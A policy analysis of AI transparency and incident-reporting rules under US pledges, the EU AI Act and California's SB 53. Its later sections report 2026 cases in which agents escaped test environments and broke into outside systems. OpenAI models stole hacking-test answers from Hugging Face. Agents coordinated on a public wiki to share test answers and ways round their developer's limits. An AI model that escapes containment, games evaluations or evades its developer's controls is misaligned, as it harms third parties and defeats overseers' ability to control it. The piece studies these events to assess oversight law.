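| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Above a classified cyber threshold | Planned release to "trusted partners" | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |

The July 2023 clause appears unchanged in OpenAI's copy of the pledge, *Moving AI governance forward*. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out within days that the clause left out models no more capable than GPT-4. The September version applied to eight other companies, which Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Second Round of Voluntary Commitments from Companies developing Artificial Intelligence Systems* lists as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta therefore kept the wording that is harder to apply, since a company knows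 which of its own models is best but can dispute which of its competitors' models is. Both White House versions also cover only models that are more powerful "overall", so a model that is much better at hacking but slightly worse at everything else may not be covered.

Under the AI Act, a provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU as part of a business activity, whether or not users pay. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. A much-improved update may therefore not count as a new placing on the market, but the Code still requires a new assessment if the changes undermine the provider's case that the risk is acceptable.

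The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. The transparency report is due before or at the time of deployment.

SB 53's compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. But when a smaller model learns from a larger model's answers, the formula doesn't mention the compute used for the larger one. Late amendments excluded every model below the threshold, according to the California State Assembly analysis, so the smaller model could be nearly as capable as the larger one and still fall outside the act. The act's findings acknowledge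 that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need another law.

SB 53 doesn't define "new", and it lets large developers define "substantially modified" in their frameworks. A company could give a model a web browser and ten times as long to work on each problem without changing its weights. The model could then do considerably more damage, yet the company could argue that it hadn't modified the model. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code shows a better approach. Its examples of when to run extra tests include changes in the computing power a model uses to answer and in its "affordances", which include its tools.

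### Three releases in 2025

In spring and summer 2025, three leading developers each released a major model without a system card.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March under the label "experimental", first to paying subscribers and within days to all users of its app. In early April Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google hadn't published a model card because experimental releases were a limited way to gather feedback. Doshi said Google had tested the model for safety and would publish the card at general availability. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release and two months before general availability.

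Google had promised the White House a report on each significant public release within scope. It advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader on a popular chatbot ranking, so the model was in scope whether "current" in the pledge meant July 2023 or March 2025. The pledge has no exception for experiments, and a model that anyone can open in an app is public in the ordinary sense. But the pledge sets no deadline, so Google could say that it kept its promise three weeks late, or even that it wasn't late. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Those commitments include public transparency but also set no date, so the complaint is stronger on their purpose than on their wording.

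OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, at first only to software developers. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and would therefore not get its own system card, and OpenAI never published one. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that it did about as well as the older GPT-4o on standard safety tests and was no more intelligent than o3. That day, OpenAI also began publishing safety scores for its models on a web page, including some for GPT-4.1. The scores covered areas such as forbidden content, jailbreaks and factual errors, but not dangerous capabilities.

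This resembles the earlier hypothetical in which a company skips a report because a stronger model exists. If the frontier is fixed as of July 2023, the pledge required a report for GPT-4.1, which was more powerful than GPT-4, one of the models the pledge names as the frontier. If the frontier moves as stronger models are released, OpenAI was probably right that GPT-4.1 fell short of it. The pledge's phrase "any currently released models" supports either reading.

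OpenAI's reason made sense as a matter of priorities, since it released o3, with a full system card, two days after GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems in a standard software-engineering test, against 33% for GPT-4o, and could take in about eight times as much text at once. The AI Security Institute lists a change in how much text a model can take in as a reason for new tests. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, also reported that training GPT-4.1 on insecure code produced harmful answers to unrelated questions more often than the same training had with GPT-4o. A reader would expect a system card to address this finding, though it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was dangerous without that training.

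xAI released Grok 4, its new flagship model, on 9 July, a day after its chatbot had posted antisemitic messages on X. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) cites later criticism of xAI's opaque testing and lack of public reports. xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results at the time. The model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release, and xAI doesn't appear to have explained the delay. xAI had signed neither White House pledge, so it was bound only by the Seoul commitments, and it had promised less than Google or OpenAI about reporting on individual models.

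None of the three companies broke a law by releasing its model without a card. The AI Act's duties for such models began 24 days after the release of Grok 4, the last of the three.

SB 53 would probably have changed two of the three cases. A repeat of Grok 4's delay would be a violation if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Grok 4 very likely was. Google could argue that an "experimental" release falls under the exception for evaluating a model, since it said the purpose was to get feedback. That would be hard to defend for an app open to everyone, but easier for a preview with a few hundred testers. The claim that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model would depend on its training compute, but outsiders couldn't check it because OpenAI hasn't published that figure.

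### Whether publication has become more prompt

| Model | Release | System or model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
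| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None |

Developers began publishing cards more promptly, but most of the improvement came before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI published its card on the day of release in September 2025, ten days before Governor Newsom signed the act. Google did the same in November, after the signing, and may have been preparing for the law, but the EU's new duties and the criticism of that summer's releases are at least as likely to be the reason. The two 2026 releases, from Anthropic and OpenAI, add little evidence about the law's effect because both companies had usually published cards with their main models before anyone required it.

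Tran describes SB 53 as formalising what a few developers already did while compelling others to catch up. The table fits the first part of that description better than the second. The law may still prevent backsliding, because a company that repeated Google's three-week delay would now risk a penalty. The table covers eight releases, nearly all prominent, so it can't show whether companies have become more prompt with minor models, which they are most likely to call "not frontier".

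### "Covered frontier model"

The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), moves the decision about scope from developers to government officials. It directs them to use its classified cyber tests to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that this could signal a move away from thresholds based on computing power.

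A test of hacking ability should reflect a model's danger better than a count of arithmetic operations, because it would cover a small model that hacks well and exclude a large one that doesn't. But it would also exclude a model that is poor at hacking, even if that model could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

The order lets developers offer access "for a period of up to 30 days" before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. A developer that offered only a week would still be within the text. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public may wait longer, because these partners usually get access first. They add that the order contains no penalty for developers that opt out and no power to block a release. The order also expressly states that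 it does not create a mandatory licence.

Officials finished the detailed framework by early August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the government will share the classified threshold with developers only "as appropriate". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that the companies that met at the White House agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the unknowns. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director did not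 say which companies were taking part. Companies have little room to interpret these rules, but outsiders can't tell whether a particular release followed them.

Some critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group generally opposed to the administration, describes the events that followed the order in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. OpenAI received approval for a broad launch on 8 July.

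All this happened before officials had finished the framework, so the order allowed the release that OpenAI delayed. By the standard used here, the delay counts as stronger practice. But OpenAI may have been reacting to what had just happened to Anthropic rather than to the wording of the order, and there is no public evidence that anyone used those 12 days to find or fix a fault.

### Releases to selected partners

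The 2023 White House pledge and the AI Act also classify a limited release such as the GPT-5.6 preview differently. Under the pledge, the preview wasn't a public release, so no report was due until the broad launch. Under the AI Act, its status depends on whether OpenAI supplied the model to anyone in the EU. If every partner was American, OpenAI had not yet placed the model on the EU market.

Under SB 53, whether a developer has deployed a model by sharing it with partners depends on their purpose. If a bank uses the model to find vulnerabilities in its own software, the developer has deployed it and must publish a transparency report by the first day of the preview. A laboratory that attacks the same model to test its safeguards is evaluating it, as is the NSA when it runs its benchmark. Many partners will do both, and the developer will be the first to judge which purpose is "primary".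 A company could postpone its report until the general launch by calling every early customer an evaluator, but that would be hard to reconcile with the act's instruction to read it liberally, particularly if the customers were paying.

### Use inside the company

A model may be most dangerous before outsiders can use it. Staff may use it with fewer filters, give it access to the company's code and computers, and let it help build its successor. The Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

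SB 53 doesn't require a public report when a company gives a model only to its own staff, because that isn't deployment to a third party. A large developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of that risk. The word "any" leaves a gap similar to the one in Order 14110, since a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The developer's duty to follow its own framework partly closes the gap, but only if the framework sets definite times for assessments.

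The law lets a developer choose any "reasonable" schedule for these summaries. Under a yearly schedule, a company could train a model, use it internally and replace it between two summaries. Within the Office, only staff with a specific need to know may see the reports. The public therefore can't find out which schedules companies have chosen, or whether any of them has reported a serious concern.

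The Code applies earlier in a model's life. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, a signatory's framework must take account of models it is developing or using as well as those it sells. The company could, for example, plan to run the quick tests mentioned earlier whenever training compute doubles or before more than a hundred employees get access. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. If the results are worrying, the company must investigate further or carry out the full assessment early. Otherwise the full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market, so a model that is never marketed may never get one.

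It is less clear that the AI Act itself covers such a model. Its recital 97 says that the duties should not apply to a provider's own model used only for internal processes, provided that these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If a company keeps its best model in-house to write the code for the next one, it could argue that its current products would run without the model. The Commission could reply that the next product wouldn't exist without it. The Commission's argument seems closer to the purpose of the Code, but a recital only guides interpretation. Some lawyers also rely on the Act's separate exemption for research, and the dispute over whether it applies matters most for test agents that escape.

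Companies' public disclosures about internal use are mostly voluntary and uneven. OpenAI's accounts of how it monitored Codex and Astra, and Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, go beyond what SB 53 requires companies to publish. But even a system card published on release day may describe a model that employees have been using for weeks.

### Models judged as safe as an earlier one

The Code requires less work from a company when a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed. Among other conditions, the model's benchmark scores must be essentially no higher than the assessed model's, and there must be no known change that would materially increase the risk.

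The company can skip outside evaluation for such a model, and the Future of Life Institute explains that it also doesn't have to publish summaries of its framework and Model Report. It doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months either, which the Code otherwise requires for a company's most capable models. It must still assess the model and send the AI Office a report before the model goes on the market, but it can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that remain appropriate. These lighter requirements follow from the Code's principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, and they leave a company's specialists more time for the models most likely to be dangerous.

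OpenAI defended GPT-4.1 with an informal version of the same argument when Heidecke compared the model with GPT-4o and found no new safety risk. Under the Code, OpenAI would have had to make that case separately for each systemic risk and submit it to a regulator. It might well have succeeded for biological weapons, but cyber offence would have been harder because GPT-4.1 was much better at writing software. If OpenAI had succeeded on every risk, the public would still have received no summary, just as when a developer calls a model "not frontier", but the AI Office would have seen the reasons.

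The comparison also mainly covers what a model can do, but a "similarly safe" model may be much cheaper than its predecessor. A 90% price cut could give far more people who want to manipulate an election access to the same persuasive capabilities. The Act's definition of systemic risk takes a model's reach into account, so a careful company would treat the lower price as a change that could materially increase the risk. A less careful company could cite identical benchmark scores and claim the exemption.

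## Serious incidents and critical safety incidents

A model can cause harm even if its developer has judged it "similarly safe" or is still testing it. If the harm is bad enough, the developer must report it to officials. The AI Act calls such an event a "serious incident", and California's SB 53 calls it a "critical safety incident". Both definitions depend mostly on deaths, injuries and large losses. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) left their test environments several times and entered other organisations' computers. No injuries have been reported, so the developers had to decide whether these events met the definitions.

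### The AI Act's definition

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, covers a malfunction of an AI system, or an incident involving one, if it "directly or indirectly" results in at least one of these outcomes:

- someone's death, or serious damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
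- serious damage to property or the environment

All of these are harms that have already happened, so an agent that breaks into a hospital's network and leaves without damaging anything may not have caused a serious incident. The words "directly or indirectly" allow a less direct link between the model and the harm, but a harm must still have happened.

Fundamental rights are the most open to argument, because a right can be infringed without physical damage. If an agent copied a database of European customers, that might lead to a breach of EU data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The definition doesn't specify whose obligations must have been infringed, so a failure by the company that held the database might be enough. As DLA Piper notes, the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and companies have complained that this makes it hard to design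 a reporting process.

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Samwald and colleagues turned that phrase into deadlines for companies that signed the Code of Practice.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
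| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The time to report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and it doesn't need proof. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, points out that the deadline for infrastructure disruptions applies even if the company only reasonably suspects that its model caused them. The company must send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

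The Code sets a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) doesn't mention them. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the Commission has interpreted serious incidents to include such breaches, but only in non-binding guidance. A signatory could therefore argue that a breach causing none of the four outcomes listed in the Act is not a serious incident, so the deadline doesn't apply. That argument fits the Act's wording, but it would leave the deadline with little purpose, since it would cover only breaches that caused one of those outcomes.

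The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky for companies. It published a template for incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Companies therefore have less reason to stay silent when they are unsure whether an event qualifies, although a report may still prompt awkward questions.

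### Near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition includes both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. Researchers who study accidents usually want to know about near misses too.

The AI Act doesn't mention near misses, but the Code does. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a consultant's analysis, identifies three measures that use the term. A signatory must consider near misses when it looks for systemic risks, and must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. Near misses can also be grounds for updating the Model Report it sends to the AI Office.

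None of these measures sets a deadline for reporting a near miss. The AI Office might learn of one through an updated Model Report, perhaps months later, but only if the company thought the near miss had changed its assessment of its own model. The company has an obvious interest in finding that nothing important has changed.

### SB 53's definition

California's definition of a critical safety incident has four limbs:

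1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

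The first three limbs require actual harm. For the second, the harm must reach SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, which officials would almost certainly notice without a report. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most powerful model in the world, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under the first limb until someone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the law should cover theft and loss of control even when no harm follows.

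Only the fourth part of the definition can apply before anyone is hurt. To apply it, the developer must decide whether the model was deceptive, which may depend on what a program "intended", and whether the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that the developer may not know either without an investigation, and that a reporting system is supposed to produce that information rather than require it in advance.

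California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Fischer and Presta report that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition but, from the start of 2027, shorten the 15-day deadline to 72 hours. An event that falls outside California's definition will probably fall outside theirs too.

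A California report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a brief description, and state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A report under the Code must also include the chain of events, an analysis of the root cause and the company's response. California's question about internal use shows that the legislature expected developers to report some incidents with unreleased models. The main obstacle to such reports in California is the requirement of harm. In the EU, a company can also dispute whether the law covers a model that is still in testing.

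### Four cases

In spring 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents began using DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit, as a message board. *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), an AFP story, reports that the agents left about 18,000 messages, exchanging answers to test questions and advice on getting around OpenAI's limits. Outside researchers revealed this on 4 September, and OpenAI then confirmed it. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known for weeks.

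Hennis reasonably found it hard to fit the wiki into Article 3(49). Nobody was injured, no infrastructure failed, and it is hard to call filling a disused website with chatter serious harm to property. It doesn't clearly fit the Code's cybersecurity category either, because anyone could edit the site and the agents didn't need to break in.

The case for reporting under California's fourth limb is somewhat stronger, because agents helping one another evade their developer's controls fits much of its description. But the state would also have to show that the agents used deception and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The wiki was more alarming for what it suggested agents might do next than for any damage it did, so it is a good example of a near miss.

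In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download software. Independent security researchers disclosed this on 11 September and said the agents had targeted the registry, including by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' other claims, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

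If OpenAI's version is right, there was probably no incident under either law. If the researchers are right, it was an attempted attack with no known harm. That would make it a near miss too, and potentially a grave one, since many other programs rely on code from a registry like this.

On 16 July, the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. They had been taking a hacking test in a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the attack involved tens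 of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and compromised part of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service.

This is the clearest of OpenAI's three cases under the Code, because an outside company suffered a real breach. It is less clear under the Act. Fischer and Presta think Article 3(49) arguably doesn't apply, because the attack caused none of the listed harms. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about Hugging Face in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

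Arnold and Llerena tested the break-in against the fourth category in California's definition of a critical safety incident. The models may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, or they may have used every means available without hiding anything. The definition excludes behavior during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The attack happened during an evaluation designed to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. The hardest condition to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries to be far from the disasters the law describes.

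Still, a developer can hardly be blamed for reading SB 53 narrowly when the state does the same. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the break-in showed that OpenAI's models could attack a real company in this way, which a sceptic could have doubted before July. Yet California officials said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

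According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, one of Anthropic's recent models reached the internet during testing and gained what Euronews called "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed this within days of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and later published a detailed report. The legal analysis is much the same as for OpenAI's incident. The breaches fit the Code's five-day category, but there was no reported injury or large loss that would trigger California's first three limbs.

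### What the companies filed

| Case | Report and recipient | When | Was there a clear duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSEwiki, spring 2026 | A report to the AI Office, according to AFP; none, according to Euractiv | If filed, by 7 September | No |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | No formal report to the AI Office | As of 18 September | No, and the facts are disputed |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI notified the AI Office | Reportedly before its public statement of 21 July | Arguable in the EU; California said no |
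| Anthropic and three organisations, summer 2026 | Anthropic informed the Commission; no formal incident report confirmed | Reportedly before its public statement in July | Arguable in the EU; doubtful in California |

Neither company is publicly known to have reported any of the four to California. The state keeps individual reports confidential, so the public might not see a voluntary one.

The dates for Hugging Face and Anthropic rest on weak evidence. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official telling reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. Telling an official about a problem also may not count as filing the initial report that the Code requires. If OpenAI filed one before 21 July, it did so within five days of Hugging Face's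 disclosure.

The conflict over whether OpenAI reported the DSEwiki event is harder to resolve. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report." AFP and Hennis took this to mean a report about the wiki. If they were right, OpenAI reported an event that probably didn't qualify. Euractiv, however, reported on 18 September that OpenAI had notified the AI Office about Hugging Face but not about the wiki.

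Regnier's quoted words don't name the incident, so he may have meant the Hugging Face report. Euractiv's account is more specific because it separates the three OpenAI incidents. Fischer and Presta, Herbosch, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also state that OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore more likely reported the break-in but not the other two incidents, though the filings aren't public and AFP's version can't be ruled out.

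Euractiv infers from this pattern that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, which is plausible because the Hugging Face incident was the worst of the three. But if AFP was right, OpenAI reported a strange but fairly harmless event and not an alleged attack on a software registry, and it is hard to find a consistent reading of the definition that explains both choices. OpenAI might not have believed the researchers' claims. Being unable to confirm them wouldn't fully justify not reporting, because the Code also covers reasonable suspicion. But the suspicion must concern a serious incident, and an attempt without known harm probably isn't one.

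By the standard set out at the start, reporting the Hugging Face break-in strengthened practice, because OpenAI could have credibly argued that it didn't have to. Not reporting the RubyGems incident didn't clearly weaken practice, since a plain reading of Article 3(49) didn't require a report. But it left the AI Office without a formal account from OpenAI of an event that outsiders considered serious.

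The same break-in therefore led to a report in Brussels and none in California, where OpenAI is based, mostly because the definitions differ. The Code has a category for cybersecurity breaches, while California's law covers a breach only if it injures someone, causes a catastrophe or involves deception of the developer.

Outsiders discovered much of what the public now knows. Researchers revealed the wiki and RubyGems incidents, and Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion into its systems. Hennis points out that the Code's list of possible monitoring methods includes watching public forums and software repositories for patterns of use. DSEwiki was a public forum and RubyGems a software repository, so a company using that method might have found both incidents. But the Code lets signatories choose which methods to use, and they can't report incidents they don't know about.

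### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

All four events apparently happened during training, testing or other internal work. Several lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to that stage, in which case an incident's seriousness makes no difference.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, which Küsters wrote for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and the test was internal. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models that have been placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports this argument, since it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities"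 before they are placed on the market, according to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The strongest reply is that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already released and available in Europe, as the European Digital SME Alliance pointed out. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market, which doesn't describe testing a model that customers can already use. OpenAI could respond that the unreleased model did most of the damage, or that it was testing a special version of Sol without the safeguards customers get. The first response would depend on technical evidence about what each agent did. The second is weaker, because both versions would probably count as the same model under the Commission's guidelines.

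The strength of the exemption as a defence may depend heavily on whether the model had been released when the incident happened. OpenAI received approval for the broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July, apparently days before the break-in. The wiki and RubyGems incidents took place in the spring, so the exemption would be a much better defence for them if those agents ran on models that OpenAI hadn't yet released. The same question applies to Anthropic's model.

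The EU AI Act's preamble provides another argument for a wider reach. Recital 115 says that a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Development normally happens before release, so the drafters seem to have had at least some pre-release incidents in mind. But a recital can't override an article. A court could also reconcile the two by reading "development" in the recital as further development of models already on the market.

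The weakest argument against the exemption is probably that the test took place "in real world conditions", which Article 2(8) excludes from it. Agents did attack a real company, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside one.

Some exemption is justified, because researchers couldn't work if every failed experiment fell under product law. An exemption makes less sense once an experiment affects people who never agreed to take part. Developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release, often with fewer safeguards, so exempting all such tests would leave out the period when a serious accident may be most likely. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and commercial flights.

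The Commission may be able to avoid part of the dispute. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe and have continuing duties to assess the models' risks and keep the models secure. The Commission could treat the break-ins as evidence that a company had neglected those duties, without proving that each one was a reportable serious incident. The companies could answer that the duties apply only to the models they sell, which would raise the original question again in a narrower form.

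### From information requests to possible investigations

The Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026, after all four events. In early September, while the Commission was looking into the wiki, it warned the industry to take incident reports seriously. Regnier told reporters that the EU had seen "many losses of control recently".

The first formal step became public on 9 October, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had sent information requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face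 first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the targets of an inquiry. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face even though it could have argued that it had no duty to, but the Office still lacked information it wanted. An information request puts more pressure on a provider than voluntary reporting does, because the Commission can fine the provider for an incomplete or misleading answer.

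By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents is especially useful because companies have to answer it whether or not they think each event met the definition in Article 3(49). The AI Office could therefore learn about near misses even though the Code sets no deadline for reporting them.

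According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The dates could also help the companies. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but nobody has tested whether the Commission can fine a provider for conduct that ended before its power to fine began in August 2026. It would have an easier case against a failure that continued after its powers began, such as weak controls that a company hadn't fixed or a report that it hadn't filed.

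### What changed afterwards

OpenAI's position changed more than any law did. In early September, after confirming the wiki incident, the company said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting unexpected behaviour by its systems, and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. It published the framework on 16 September, along with further examples of models taking actions it hadn't intended. Euractiv described the framework as internal and meant to speed up reporting.

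This goes beyond what the company had published before. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute quoted OpenAI as saying it had formal incident response plans, with escalation thresholds and staff on call. Those plans mostly concerned what happened inside the company. The institute found no information about a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

Both companies have since been slow to tell outsiders about incidents. After OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox, Fischer and Presta report. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an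 outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Under the Code, a company sends a quick first report, then regular updates and a later final report. This would address OpenAI's problem, since a company doesn't have to finish investigating before it sends the first report.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If OpenAI keeps its wider reporting rules in a separate document, its duty to follow its framework won't cover them, just as Anthropic's duty doesn't cover its voluntary policy.

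On 21 August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It was the first major developer to do so, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It proposed defining these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

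The word "could" would make this definition less dependent on harm than three of the four parts of the existing one. It would very probably cover the Hugging Face break-in, and the RubyGems incident if the researchers' account is right and confidential information was at risk. It would leave out DSEwiki, which had no relevant security controls to bypass. It would also leave out a model that sabotaged its developer's own safety research, because no third party would be involved. OpenAI was therefore asking to extend the law, but mainly to cover incidents like the one that had just embarrassed it.

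The definition of a critical safety incident does not appear to have changed since OpenAI made its request. The legislative session ended ten days after the request, which left little time to pass a bill, and on 30 November Fischer and Presta still described the definition as narrow.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours of certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred. These events included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. The Hugging Face incident would have been much more likely to meet that definition, though a developer could still have argued about whether the risk had demonstrably increased.

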